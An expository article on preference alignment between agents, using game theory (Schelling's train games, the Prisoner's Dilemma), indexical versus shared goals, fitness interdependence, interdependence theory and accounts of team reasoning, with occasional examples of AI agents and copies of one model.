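# Preference Alignment Between Agents: Similar Goals, Shared Outcomes and Being on the Same Team

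## Games, payoffs and the range from common interest to pure opposition

Preference alignment between agents is the extent to which two or more agents favour the same outcomes. An agent is anything that acts as though it ranks possible outcomes and pursues the ones it ranks higher, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most formal work on the subject uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what several agents do. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers do not always mean the same thing when they call agents "aligned".

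Suppose a company builds two identical robots and programs each to collect as much fuel as it can for itself. Are the robots aligned? The same sentence describes both goals, but at a depot with ten litres of fuel, every litre one robot takes is a litre the other cannot have. If the depot also has a door that opens only when both robots push, each needs the other's help to get any fuel, even though their programs are unchanged.

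Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind with working software. The company told three copies of the same AI model to each rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, so their instructions conflicted even though the agents were as similar as possible. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed.

### Outcomes and utilities

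An outcome is one complete way an interaction can turn out, given what every agent does. An agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. These preferences need not be selfish. In *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, a chapter of their textbook on multi-agent systems, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) point out that calling an agent "self-interested" means only that it has its own view of which states of the world are good, and that this view can include good things happening to others.

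The numbers describe how the agent treats risk as well as how it ranks outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to construct them. The agent's best outcome is given a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the agent considers exactly as good as that outcome. If the agent's preferences meet six consistency conditions (one is that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), the agent always chooses as if it were maximising the average, or expected, value of these numbers.

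If *u* is a utility function for an agent, then *au* + *b* describes the same preferences for any positive *a* and any *b*. For example, suppose a robot has utility 0 for an empty tank, 6 for a half-full one and 10 for a full one. It is indifferent between a half-full tank for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of a full tank and otherwise an empty one, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. Doubling every number and adding 3 gives utilities of 3, 15 and 23. The gamble is now worth 0.6 × 23 + 0.4 × 3 = 15, so the robot is still indifferent.

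An agent's payoff is the utility it gets from an outcome. This need not be proportional to its material payoff, which is the money, fuel or points it receives. Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe that most people would take a guaranteed $999,999 over an even chance of $2 million or nothing, although the gamble pays slightly more on average. Their utility does not increase in proportion to the money they have.

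### One train journey, three games

A payoff table lists one agent's actions as rows and the other's as columns. Each cell is an outcome, with the row agent's payoff first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling used one story to separate the main types of game. Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each choose a station to get off at. Schelling changed only who gets a prize and under what conditions. He described the prizes in words, and the numbers below are the simplest that fit.

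In one version, both men win if they get off at the same station, whichever it is.

| Common-payoff game | Moriarty: first station | Moriarty: second station |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: first station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes: second station** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a common-payoff game, meaning that in every outcome all agents get the same payoff. A best response is a strategy that gives an agent the highest payoff it can get given what the others are doing. If Moriarty gets off at the first station, Holmes's best response is to do the same. A Nash equilibrium (from here on, simply an equilibrium) is a combination of strategies in which every agent is playing a best response, so no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Meeting at either station is an equilibrium. Although the two men have the same preferences, they can still miss each other by choosing different stations.

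In another version, Holmes wins if they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins if they get off at the same one.

| Constant-sum game | Moriarty: first station | Moriarty: second station |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: first station** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Holmes: second station** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The payoffs add up to 1 in every cell, so one man's gain is the other's loss. Games like this are called constant-sum, or zero-sum when the total is zero. No cell of this table is an equilibrium, because the loser in each would rather have chosen the other station. If the agents may randomise, there is an equilibrium in which each tosses a fair coin, because neither can then do better by favouring a station. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise. The Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on Schelling's award credits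 this result with setting the stage for his work. The constant-sum class is useful mainly for two agents. With three or more it means little, because adding a powerless bystander whose payoff cancels out everyone else's turns any game into a zero-sum one.

Schelling's remaining version rewards both men for meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at the other.

| Mixed-motive game | Moriarty: first station | Moriarty: second station |
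|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: first station** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes: second station** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The two men's interests partly agree and partly clash, so this is a mixed-motive game. It is known in textbooks as the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to see a film together but prefer different films. Both ways of meeting are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each man picks his own favourite station with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than he would get from meeting at the other man's favourite station.

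The mixed-motive table also shows why adding up payoffs requires care. Welfare is the sum or average of the agents' payoffs in an outcome, so the two meetings tie with a total of 3 each. Multiplying Holmes's payoffs by ten changes the totals to 21 and 12 but leaves Holmes's preferences unchanged. Any statement about welfare therefore assumes an exchange rate between one agent's units and another's. Pareto dominance is a weaker comparison that needs no exchange rate. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if at least one agent prefers it and no agent prefers the other. Either meeting Pareto-dominates a missed meeting, whatever the units.

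### Schelling's two limiting cases

Before Schelling, game theorists sorted games into zero-sum and everything else. He objected that this left out pure collaboration, the opposite of pure conflict, and he made these the two extremes, with mixed games between them. He described preferences as having perfect positive, perfect negative or "imperfect" correlation, but he did not score games from −1 to +1. He plotted each outcome as a point, with one agent's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The points lie along a rising line in a pure common-interest game and along a falling line in a pure-conflict game. In a mixed game, at least one pair of points slopes up and at least one pair slopes down.

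Schelling added in a footnote that, strictly, the lines must be straight. Agents can agree on the order of all outcomes and still disagree about gambles. Suppose two robots share one tank, and both prefer full to half-full and half-full to empty. Robot A's utilities are 10, 8 and 0; Robot B's are 10, 2 and 0. Given the choice of a half-full tank or a coin toss between full and empty, A would choose the half-full tank (8 against an expected 5) and B would choose the toss (an expected 5 against 2). If we plot A's utilities against B's, the points lie on a line that rises all the way but bends. If the points lie on a straight rising line, each agent's utility function is a rescaling of the other's, and they agree about every gamble too. The straight-line test also works when the agents' utilities are in different units. Two agents with payoffs of 1 and 100 in the same cell may have identical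 preferences, in which case rescaling one agent's payoffs turns the game into a common-payoff game.

Classifying a game also requires a complete list of its possible outcomes. Schelling noted that if one partner in a common-interest game can threaten sabotage unless the other pays a bribe, paying the bribe is another outcome that lies off the rising line, so the game is mixed.

The same three classes organise current work on AI systems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "miscoordination" only for failures among agents with the same objectives and "conflict" only for failures in mixed-motive settings. They warn that symmetrical goals do not guarantee common interest. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have matching goals but opposed preferences, whereas two members of a team that wins or loses together have identical preferences.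 On a real sports team, players' preferences rarely match exactly, because each player may also want to score the winning point. Designers can give two AI systems exactly the same objective, so pure common interest is less unusual among AI systems, though Hammond and colleagues still expect the vast majority of real interactions to be mixed-motive.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game gets its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs:

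| Prisoner's Dilemma | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Agent 2 defects, Agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Agent 1 in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. Agent 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1. This is the only equilibrium, although both prefer the outcome in which each gets 3. If the payoffs are measured on a common scale, total welfare is 2 when both defect, compared with 6 when both cooperate.

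Any table has this structure if exploiting a cooperator beats mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and mutual defection beats cooperating alone. The numbers are payoffs, so they already include whatever concern the agents have for each other. If they were instead litres of fuel, and each robot valued the other's litres exactly as much as its own, the true payoffs would be 6 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each when only one robot defects and 2 each for mutual defection, which would make cooperating dominant.

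Talking beforehand does not help in a single round, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs. Repetition can help if the agents expect to meet again and care enough about later rounds. It is then an equilibrium for each agent to cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good.

The standard analysis also faces a long-standing objection when the agents are near-copies, like the two robots at the depot. If one robot's program leads it to cooperate, the other's very probably does too, and a payoff of 3 is better than 1. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what one should expect given that one performs it, supports this reasoning. Causal decision theory, which the standard analysis follows, rejects it because one robot's choice does not cause the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers have argued over the two theories since 1969.

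### What agents want, what they can do, and what happens

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents reach a bad result without making any mistakes. In other cases, a bad result can come from incompetence, and a good one from luck or a well-drafted contract. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish these causes with an example about two self-driving cars. Each car chooses between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both choose the autobahn and by 2 if both choose the beachfront road.

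The cars' preferences depend only on the payoffs. Each car most prefers to have the autobahn to itself, but they cannot both have that. They therefore cannot average a payoff of 6, and the best average they can achieve is 4, with one car on each road.

The cars' abilities are a separate matter, and they can be individual or joint. Individually, a car may or may not be good at working out its best response. Here the best response is always the autobahn, which gives a payoff of 3 instead of 2 if the other car is there and 6 instead of 0 if it is not. Two cars that both choose their best response therefore end up in the same traffic jam with 3 each. Jointly, they may or may not have a way to do better. If they could commit to a coin toss over who takes the autobahn, each could expect 4.

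The average payoff can therefore be 4 or 3, or 0 if both cars mistakenly take the beachfront, even though the preferences are the same every time. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that alignment should be measured over all the outcomes of a game, not just those that competent agents would reach. They considered writing the agents' joint abilities into the game itself, so that cars with a shared coin play a different game from cars without one. That is a legitimate way to model the situation, but they rejected it because it mixes up how far agents agree with how well they work together. Under their approach, a high alignment score does not by itself guarantee a good result.

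The word "alignment" covers at least four relations between agents such as the two robots at the depot. Two agents have the same kind of goal when one description, such as "as much fuel as possible for me", fits both their goals. They want the same outcome when they rank the states of the world alike, whoever benefits. They share a fate when circumstances make their payoffs rise and fall together, whether or not either cares about the other. They are on the same team when each asks "what should we do?" and then does its part.

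## Having the same kind of goal, wanting the same outcome, and sharing a fate

Two identical robots at a fuel depot can be rivals, because each wants the fuel for itself. In *Two agents can have the same source code*, the AI researcher Joar Skalse (2018) argued from cases like this that two agents can run exactly the same code and optimise different utility functions. By his definition, an agent optimises a utility function if it pushes its surroundings towards states that have higher values under that function. If two copies of a program run in the same environment with a goal like "gain resources", each copy pushes towards states in which it holds the resources itself, so the two copies optimise different functions.

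Robert Miles, commenting under Skalse's post, traced the difference to the word "I". The instruction "maximise the resources that I have control over" is about Agent 1's resources when Agent 1 runs it and about Agent 2's resources when Agent 2 runs it. It assigns numbers to states of the world, as a utility function does, only once we know which agent "I" refers to. A goal like this is self-referring, or indexical. Agents have a shared goal, by contrast, when they rank the states of the world the same way.

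The code need not contain anything like the word "I". Another commenter, Linda Linsefors, gave the example of programs that learn by trial and error to increase a reward signal. Two copies each work to increase their own signal, and the two signals are physically separate. Chris van Merwijk went further, arguing that a difference in location is enough, so that almost all possible agents would differ from their copies in this way. That seems too strong. Two identical firefighting robots at opposite doors of a warehouse will take different actions, but if each ranks states by how much of the warehouse burns, they are working towards the same states. Van Merwijk's point does apply to a robot that tries to lower the reading on its own heat sensor, because its goal is in effect "less heat here". A designer who wants copies to share a goal has to make sure the goal is about the warehouse, not the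 sensor.

### Would very intelligent copies merge their goals?

The commenter cousin_it objected that copies would end up in conflict only if they "aren't very smart". On this view, a very smart agent would rewrite its own goal as soon as it started running, before it observed anything. Because it would not yet know which copy it was, it would adopt a sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, each weighted by the probability of being that copy.

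With two equally likely copies, the new utility function is *V* = ½*u*₁ + ½*u*₂. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, *V* is 3 if both copies cooperate, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Both copies have the same payoff in every outcome, and both do best by cooperating. At a depot with ten litres of fuel, the result depends on how the program treats risk. If its utility equals the number of litres a copy gets, *V* is 5 however the copies divide the fuel, so neither copy prefers one division to another. If its utility is the square root of that number, *V* is about 2.24 for an even split and 1.58 if one copy takes everything, so both copies want an even split.

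Skalse replied that agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate whenever they would lose less by enforcing cooperation than by fighting. He agreed that adopting a joint utility function might be an efficient way to cooperate, even through "acausal trade", a bargain between agents that cannot communicate but can each work out what the other would accept. But this applies to any agents with different preferences, so if the objection succeeded, it would show that very intelligent agents of any kind are unlikely to have different utility functions.

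cousin_it answered that copies are a special case. Identical programs reason identically until they observe something, so they hardly need to trade at all, whereas nobody could yet formalise such a trade between agents with different code. Van Merwijk then listed ways in which even copies could fail to merge their goals. An agent might need an external device to reprogram itself, and so have to observe its surroundings first. It might not know that it has copies. Its design might also make its goal hard to change: two human sociopaths could not replace their desires with an average of the two without large changes to their brains. cousin_it accepted that the objection was mostly about idealised agents, which choose a policy as if they had not yet observed anything.

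Skalse's distinction still holds after this exchange, because copies would have no reason to merge their goals if the goals were already the same. The objection does identify conditions under which conflict between copies would not last, but those conditions are hard to meet. The three copies of one AI model that Anthropic set to work on the same program did not meet them, since none knew at first that the others existed. There is also an argument that near-copies should cooperate because they reason alike, but unlike merging goals, this kind of cooperation leaves each copy's goal as selfish as before.

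### The same wish for Milan

Kant drew this distinction in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he mentions a pledge that King Francis I of France made to the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both men wanted Milan. Kant was arguing against philosophers who thought the desire for happiness could be a universal moral law because everyone has it. He wrote that if everyone acted on this desire, the result would be the opposite of harmony, because each person's will has a different object, that person's own welfare. One person's selfish purposes may agree with another's, but only by accident.

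Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" for this distinction in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel had used "subjective" and "objective" for a version of it in 1970, and later adopted Parfit's terms. Hammerton's *Patient-Relativity in Morality* explains that an agent-neutral rule gives all agents the same aim, while an agent-relative rule gives different agents different aims. Parfit's self-interest theory is agent-relative. Under this theory, each person should aim that their life go "as well as possible" for them (quoted in Adams 1989), so everyone follows the same instruction but has a different aim.

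Agent-relative aims need not be selfish. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* gives the example that I must care for my family and you must care for yours, so we have distinct aims. If one place is left in a lifeboat, two devoted parents may fight over it as fiercely as two egoists. An aim is agent-relative if it refers back to the agent who has it. Buckland's *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy* accordingly reformulates the agent-neutral/relative distinction as one between considerations that involve an indexical relation between an agent and the object of its concern and those that do not.

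In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) gave an account of the content of beliefs and desires about oneself. Many philosophers had treated the content of a belief or desire as a proposition, which we can think of as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. One of the cases that troubled this view is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. He could read every fact about what the world is like, including his own biography, without learning that he is Lingens or where he is. Lewis proposed that the contents of attitudes are properties that people ascribe to themselves. To learn who he is, Lingens needs to ascribe to himself the property of being Lingens.

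The same treatment works for desires. Francis and Charles each want to have the property of ruling Milan, but only one of them can have it. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objected that Lewis's account misrepresents many desires, because people also rank outcomes in which they do not exist. Someone may want a forest to be standing in 300 years, when nobody now alive will be there to have any property. Desires like this are good candidates for shared goals, since two people can both have them without competing. But desires about a world without oneself can still conflict, as when a man wants his grandchildren to own the forest and his neighbour wants hers to own it.

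### Symmetric games and common-payoff games

Let *U*(*w*, *i*) be the value a program gives to a state of the world *w* when agent *i* runs it. Two agents running copies of the program then have the utility functions *u*₁(*w*) = *U*(*w*, 1) and *u*₂(*w*) = *U*(*w*, 2). If *U* depends on *i*, the goal is self-referring. Otherwise, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the same function, and the agents have a shared goal.

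Now put the copies in a game in which agent 1 takes action *a* and agent 2 takes action *b*. Suppose the environment treats them alike, so that exchanging their actions exchanges what happens to them. Whatever agent 1 gets when it does *a* and the other does *b*, agent 2 gets when it does *a* and the other does *b*. This makes the game symmetric:

*u*₁(*a*, *b*) = *u*₂(*b*, *a*).

If the copies have a shared goal, they get the same payoff from the same outcome, which makes it a common-payoff game:

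*u*₁(*a*, *b*) = *u*₂(*a*, *b*).

The formulas differ only in the order of the last two letters. The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies the formula for a symmetric game. For example, either agent gets 4 if it defects while the other cooperates. It does not satisfy the formula for a common-payoff game, because when only one agent defects, that agent gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Whether a game is symmetric can depend on how we name the actions. In the mixed-motive version of Schelling's story, Holmes and Moriarty both want to meet, but each has a favourite station. The game is not symmetric if the actions are labelled "first station" and "second station", because Holmes gets 2 and Moriarty gets 1 when both choose the first. It becomes symmetric if the actions have the self-referring labels "my favourite" and "his favourite", because each man gets 2 when they meet at his own favourite. The men's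 goals are self-referring in the same way, since each would prefer to meet at his own favourite.

Whether a game is symmetric also depends on the environment. If one robot starts closer to the fuel, the two robots still have the same kind of goal, but their game is no longer symmetric. A shared goal does not require a symmetric game either. A surgeon and an anaesthetist who care only about whether the patient lives are playing a common-payoff game, although they have different jobs and could not swap them.

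A game can also be both symmetric and common-payoff when the agents' goals are purely selfish. Suppose a machine at the depot with the two-robot door gives each robot five litres once they have pushed the door open. Each robot gets 5 if both push and 0 otherwise, so their payoffs are equal in every outcome. The payoff table is the same as it would be for two robots with a shared goal, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the table alone.

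### Two sailors in a leaking boat

Two sailors are in a leaking boat with a valuable cargo, and each cares only about himself. Each gives drowning a utility of 0, reaching port but not getting the cargo 4, and reaching port and getting it 10. The boat will sink unless both bail, and neither minds the work. If each thinks he has an even chance of getting the cargo once they land, reaching port is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 to each of them. At sea, each expects 7 if they both bail and 0 if they don't, so they prefer the same outcome. In port, one will get 10 and the other 4, so they want opposite outcomes.

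The sailors share a fate because the situation ties their payoffs together. Reaching port changed which outcomes were possible, but it didn't change either man's preferences. This suggests that we can tell tied payoffs from a shared goal by changing which outcomes are possible, leaving the agents as they are, and seeing whether they still agree. Two sailors who both want only to get the cargo to a hospital would agree both at sea and in port.

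Let *X* be the set of all conceivable outcomes and *F* the set of outcomes that are feasible now. Agents with a shared goal rank everything in *X* alike, while agents with merely tied payoffs rank everything in *F* alike but disagree about some outcomes outside *F*. Schelling's partners in a common-interest game stop agreeing once a bribe becomes feasible, because it adds outcomes to *F* that they rank differently.

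The test can show that agents do not have a shared goal, but passing it shows only that they agree about the outcomes tried so far. Changing the situation may also change the agents. Sailors who nearly drown together may come to care about each other, and would then share the cargo for a reason they didn't have when they set out. Agents' fates are also seldom tied together as completely as in this example. If bailing is exhausting and one man can barely keep the boat afloat alone, each would rather the other did it, so the sailors are in a mixed-motive game even before they see land.

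### Fitness interdependence

Biologists study tied payoffs because they partly explain why animals and people help each other. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) defines fitness interdependence as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes. It uses a Ferris wheel as an illustration. Two people in the same car rise and fall together, which is complete positive interdependence. People in nearby cars mostly rise and fall together. When two people are in opposite cars, one rises as the other falls, as with predator and prey. People not on the same wheel have no interdependence.

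Relatives have positive interdependence because they share genes, but unrelated organisms can have it too. Parents have a common stake in their children, and soldiers in one unit depend on each other to survive. Some ties are deliberate, such as the partnerships Maasai herders call *osotua* ("umbilical cord"), which they form through a process that Aktipis and colleagues compare to courtship. Each partner must give livestock when the other is in need, without expecting repayment. Pooling risk this way makes both herds more likely to survive.

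A tie can also be one-sided. *Cooperating to show that you care* describes the general case, in which A does something for its own reasons that happens to benefit B. B then has an interest in keeping A alive and may help A unconditionally, even if A doesn't know that B exists.

*Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* measures the strength of a tie between two individuals with a stake index, *s*, which describes how far changes in one's fitness go with changes in the other's. If helping directly lowers the helper's fitness by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*, and a share *s* of the recipient's gain comes back to the helper, then the helper benefits overall whenever *s* × *b* is greater than *c*. For example, when *c* is 1 and *b* is 4, the helper benefits if *s* is above one quarter.

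This can change the game that two individuals are playing. *Helping in humans and other animals* points out that a Prisoner's Dilemma in material payoffs may be a different game in terms of fitness. For example, suppose the numbers in Conitzer and Oesterheld's table are material payoffs, and each individual's fitness is its own payoff plus half of the other's. Mutual cooperation then gives each a fitness of 4.5. Defecting against a cooperator gives 4, cooperating with a defector gives 2, and mutual defection gives 1.5. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the other does. Biologists call this game a Prisoner's Delight.

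The numbers would be the same if each individual had no stake in the other but cared half as much about the other's material payoff as about its own. But if the partners separate and nothing one gains comes back to the other, *s* falls to zero and the Prisoner's Dilemma returns, whereas concern for the other can outlast the partnership. In people, tied payoffs and concern often occur together. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that feelings such as love, friendship and a sense of oneness with a group evolved partly to track how far people's fates are entwined. If so, real concern evolved partly as a response to tied payoffs. They add that these feelings can be misplaced. For example, a recruiter who calls strangers "brothers" may lead them to sacrifice themselves for people whose fate is not tied to theirs.

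Fitness is different from utility, though. Fitness interdependence describes what happens to organisms, and they may want something else. For example, a soldier who protects a comrade is not usually trying to replicate his genes.

### Own control, partner control and joint control

In 1978, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut published a way to analyse how people's outcomes depend on each other. *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life* (Columbus, Molho and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a couple, Ahmad and Bouke, who each decide whether to clean their home. Suppose each likes a clean home but would rather rest, and that the numbers below measure how satisfied they are, with Ahmad's first.

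| | Bouke cleans | Bouke rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Ahmad cleans** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ahmad rests** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Kelley and Thibaut split the variation in each person's outcomes into three parts. For Ahmad they are:

| Source of variation | Comparison of Ahmad's average outcomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Own control** | 2 if he cleans, 3 if he rests | −1 |
| **Partner control** | 3.5 if Bouke cleans, 1.5 if Bouke rests | +2 |
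| **Joint control** | 2.5 if they do the same thing, 2.5 if they do different things | 0 |

Bouke's effects are the same. An index of correspondence then combines the effects on both people. If *A*, *P* and *J* stand for own, partner and joint control, and the subscripts 1 and 2 for Ahmad and Bouke, the index is

2(*A*₁*P*₂ + *A*₂*P*₁ + *J*₁*J*₂) / (*A*₁² + *P*₁² + *J*₁² + *A*₂² + *P*₂² + *J*₂²).

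Each product in the numerator multiplies two effects of the same cause. *A*₁ is the effect of Ahmad's cleaning on himself and *P*₂ is its effect on Bouke, so their product is positive if the cleaning is good for both or bad for both, and negative if it is good for one and bad for the other. The denominator keeps the index between −1 (complete conflict) and +1 (complete correspondence). Each man's cleaning has an effect of −1 on himself and +2 on the other, so the index is 2(−2 − 2 + 0)/10 = −0.8.

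Suppose Ahmad and Bouke enjoy cleaning together. Cleaning together is worth 4 to each, and resting while the other cleans is worth 3. Own control is now 0, partner control is 2 and joint control is 1, so the index is 2(0 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.2.

When two people have joint control, each person's outcome depends entirely on the combination of their choices, but their preferences can agree to any degree. If Holmes and Moriarty both want to meet at a station and do not mind which one, both gain when their choices match, and the index is +1. *Conflicting Mutual Joint Control* (Kelley, Holmes and colleagues, 2009) describes the opposed case, in which one person gains from a match and the other from a mismatch. Its first example is a younger brother who wants to "hang out" with his older brother. If the older brother would rather be left alone, the index is −1.

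The analysis describes the situation, which may differ from what people want. Kelley and Thibaut used "given matrix" for a table of the outcomes that circumstances offer, and "effective matrix" for the table that people act on after taking each other's outcomes or the long run into account. A high correspondence in the given matrix ties two people's fortunes together. A high correspondence in the effective matrix may come from that tie, from concern for each other, or from both. Like a welfare total, the index also depends on the units. Multiplying Ahmad's numbers by ten moves the index for the first table from −0.8 to about −0.16.

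### How often do people's interests conflict?

Columbus and colleagues used this framework to find out what people's interactions are usually like. In one study, 284 adults in the Netherlands received seven messages a day for a week, each asking about their latest situation with another person. Participants described the situation and rated how much the two people depended on each other, who had more power and how much their interests conflicted. The conflict ratings covered whether the two people's preferred outcomes clashed and whether both could get what they preferred. Participants also rated how much each person's behaviour had benefited the other. This produced 7,248 reports.

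Most of the reported situations involved little conflict. On a scale from 1 (corresponding interests) to 5 (conflicting interests), the median was 2, and only 9.45% of situations were above the midpoint. In a parallel study of 139 couples, who reported on situations with their partners, 7.25% were above the midpoint. People cooperated less in situations with more conflict. In the study of individuals, an increase of one standard deviation in conflict was associated with a decrease of 0.28 standard deviations in how much people thought they had benefited the other person.

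One person's mood could affect both of those ratings. For a stricter check, Columbus and colleagues used the couples to compare one partner's rating of the conflict with the other partner's rating of how the first had behaved. The link remained but was weaker, at 0.13 standard deviations. Partners who described the same situation agreed only moderately about how much conflict it involved, with a correlation of 0.30.

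These answers do not directly show whether people's payoffs were tied or whether they cared about each other. A devoted couple and two colleagues with a joint bonus could both truthfully say that their preferred outcomes did not clash. But the results give some reason to think that conflict depends largely on circumstances. Average conflict was 2.10 with romantic partners and 2.41 with strangers, a small difference if affection is what aligns people's interests. The kind of person participants were dealing with explained only about 1% of the variation in conflict. Most of the variation was between situations involving the same participant, although part of that is measurement error.

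The participants in the study of individuals also played four games for money with anonymous partners. They chose once in each game, without learning what anyone else chose, and Columbus and colleagues paid out one game at random. In the table, payoffs of 1 to 4 show the structure of each game and reproduce its correspondence index. "Alone" means the other player defects.

| Game | Both cooperate | I cooperate alone | I defect alone | Both defect | Correspondence | Rated conflict (1 to 5) | Cooperated |
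|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −0.8 | 3.23 | 56.1% |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.20 | 78.9% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 81.8% |
| **Maximizing Difference** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.12 | 89.3% |

All four games are symmetric, and in each one both players have the goal "as much money as possible for me". Yet the correspondence of their interests ranges from −0.8 to 0.8 across the games. We can therefore infer very little about whether two agents will agree from their having the same self-referring goal.

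Participants also saw almost a full point more conflict in Chicken than in the Stag Hunt, although the two games have the same correspondence, so the index leaves out something that affected their ratings. Columbus and colleagues suggest that people respond more strongly to the risk of exploitation than to reasons for distrust. A player in Chicken can gain by defecting against someone who cooperates, whereas the only reason to defect in the Stag Hunt is doubt about what the other player will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more than half of the players cooperated, although each would have earned more by defecting whatever the other did, which shows that money was not all that mattered to them.

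Evolution may favour an ability to tell such situations apart. *Adaptations to infer fitness interdependence promote the evolution of cooperation* reports a model in which individuals face situations with varying degrees of common interest. Those who could infer the degree were able to act in their own best interests, and this could raise cooperation in the whole population.

### Each relation without the others

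The cases below separate the three relations. Two agents have the same kind of goal if they would state their goals in the same words, including "I" and "my". They want the same outcome only if they agree about states, including those that are not feasible now. Whether they share a fate depends on their material payoffs, such as money, fuel or survival.

| Case | Same kind of goal | Want the same outcome | Share a fate |
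|---|---|---|---|
| Francis I and Charles V each want to rule Milan. | Yes | No | No |
| Ana's only goal is "that I win the election". An admirer abroad, whom the result will not affect, has the goal "that Ana wins". | No | Yes | No |
| A smuggler who wants to sell a cargo and a customs officer who wants to destroy it are in the same leaking boat. | No | No | Yes |
| Two people in different countries want the world to be free of malaria. Neither is at risk of catching it. | Yes | Yes | No |
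| Two selfish sailors, each of whom wants the cargo for himself, are in the same leaking boat. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ana's campaign manager has the goal "that Ana wins". Both of them will be out of work if she loses. | No | Yes | Yes |

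## What it means to be on the same team

Suppose Ana and her campaign manager each phone undecided voters on the evening before the election. Neither tells the other, and both start at the top of the same list. They want the same outcome and will win or lose together, but it is less clear that they are acting as a team. Economists and philosophers have given at least three accounts of what a team is, and Ana and her manager clearly fit only one.

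### Same payoff, shared reasoning or joint commitment

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner treated a team as a group whose members all have the same payoff but have different information and control different actions. Each member *i* observes a signal *y*ᵢ about the state of the world, θ, and follows a rule αᵢ that assigns an action to each signal. The problem is to find the rules that maximise the expected value of a single payoff function:

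E[*u*(α₁(*y*₁), …, αₙ(*y*ₙ), θ)].

For example, suppose a fire is equally likely to break out at the north or south end of a warehouse, and only one of two firefighting robots can detect where it is. The payoff is 10 if both robots go to the fire, 4 if one does and 0 if neither does. If they can't communicate, the best plan is for the robot that detects the fire to go to it and the other always to go to the same end, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. With a radio, they could always get 10. The radio is therefore worth 3, even though the robots already have the same goal.

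This account requires identical payoffs, but the members need not think of themselves as a group or promise each other anything. Ana and her manager are a team in this sense, though a badly organised one. Sourbut and colleagues say their measure of collective alignment captures how far agents are "on the same team", and they mean something close to this, because the measure depends only on payoffs. But Marschak and Radner consider the problem of someone who can choose every member's rule at once. If each member instead picks its own rule, taking the others' as given, they may reach an equilibrium much worse than the best set of rules.

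Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning, in which the members solve this problem themselves. Gold explains in *Team Reasoning* that an individual reasoner asks what she wants and what she should do to achieve it, while a team reasoner asks what "we" want and what she should do to play her part. On this account, a team exists when people see their group as a single agent with an objective and reason from that objective. They do not need identical payoffs, since two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can reason this way.

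Other philosophers start from intentions. According to Michael Bratman, you and I share an intention to paint a house if each of us intends that we paint it, each intends this to happen through the other's intention and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge (we both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on). Our reasons can differ. You may want a new colour while I want to get rid of the mildew. But if you insist on red all over and I insist on blue, our plans do not fit together.

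Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who act together also need a joint commitment. If two people are walking together and one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. Bratman requires interlocking intentions and Gilbert requires mutual obligations, but neither requires the members to have the same payoffs.

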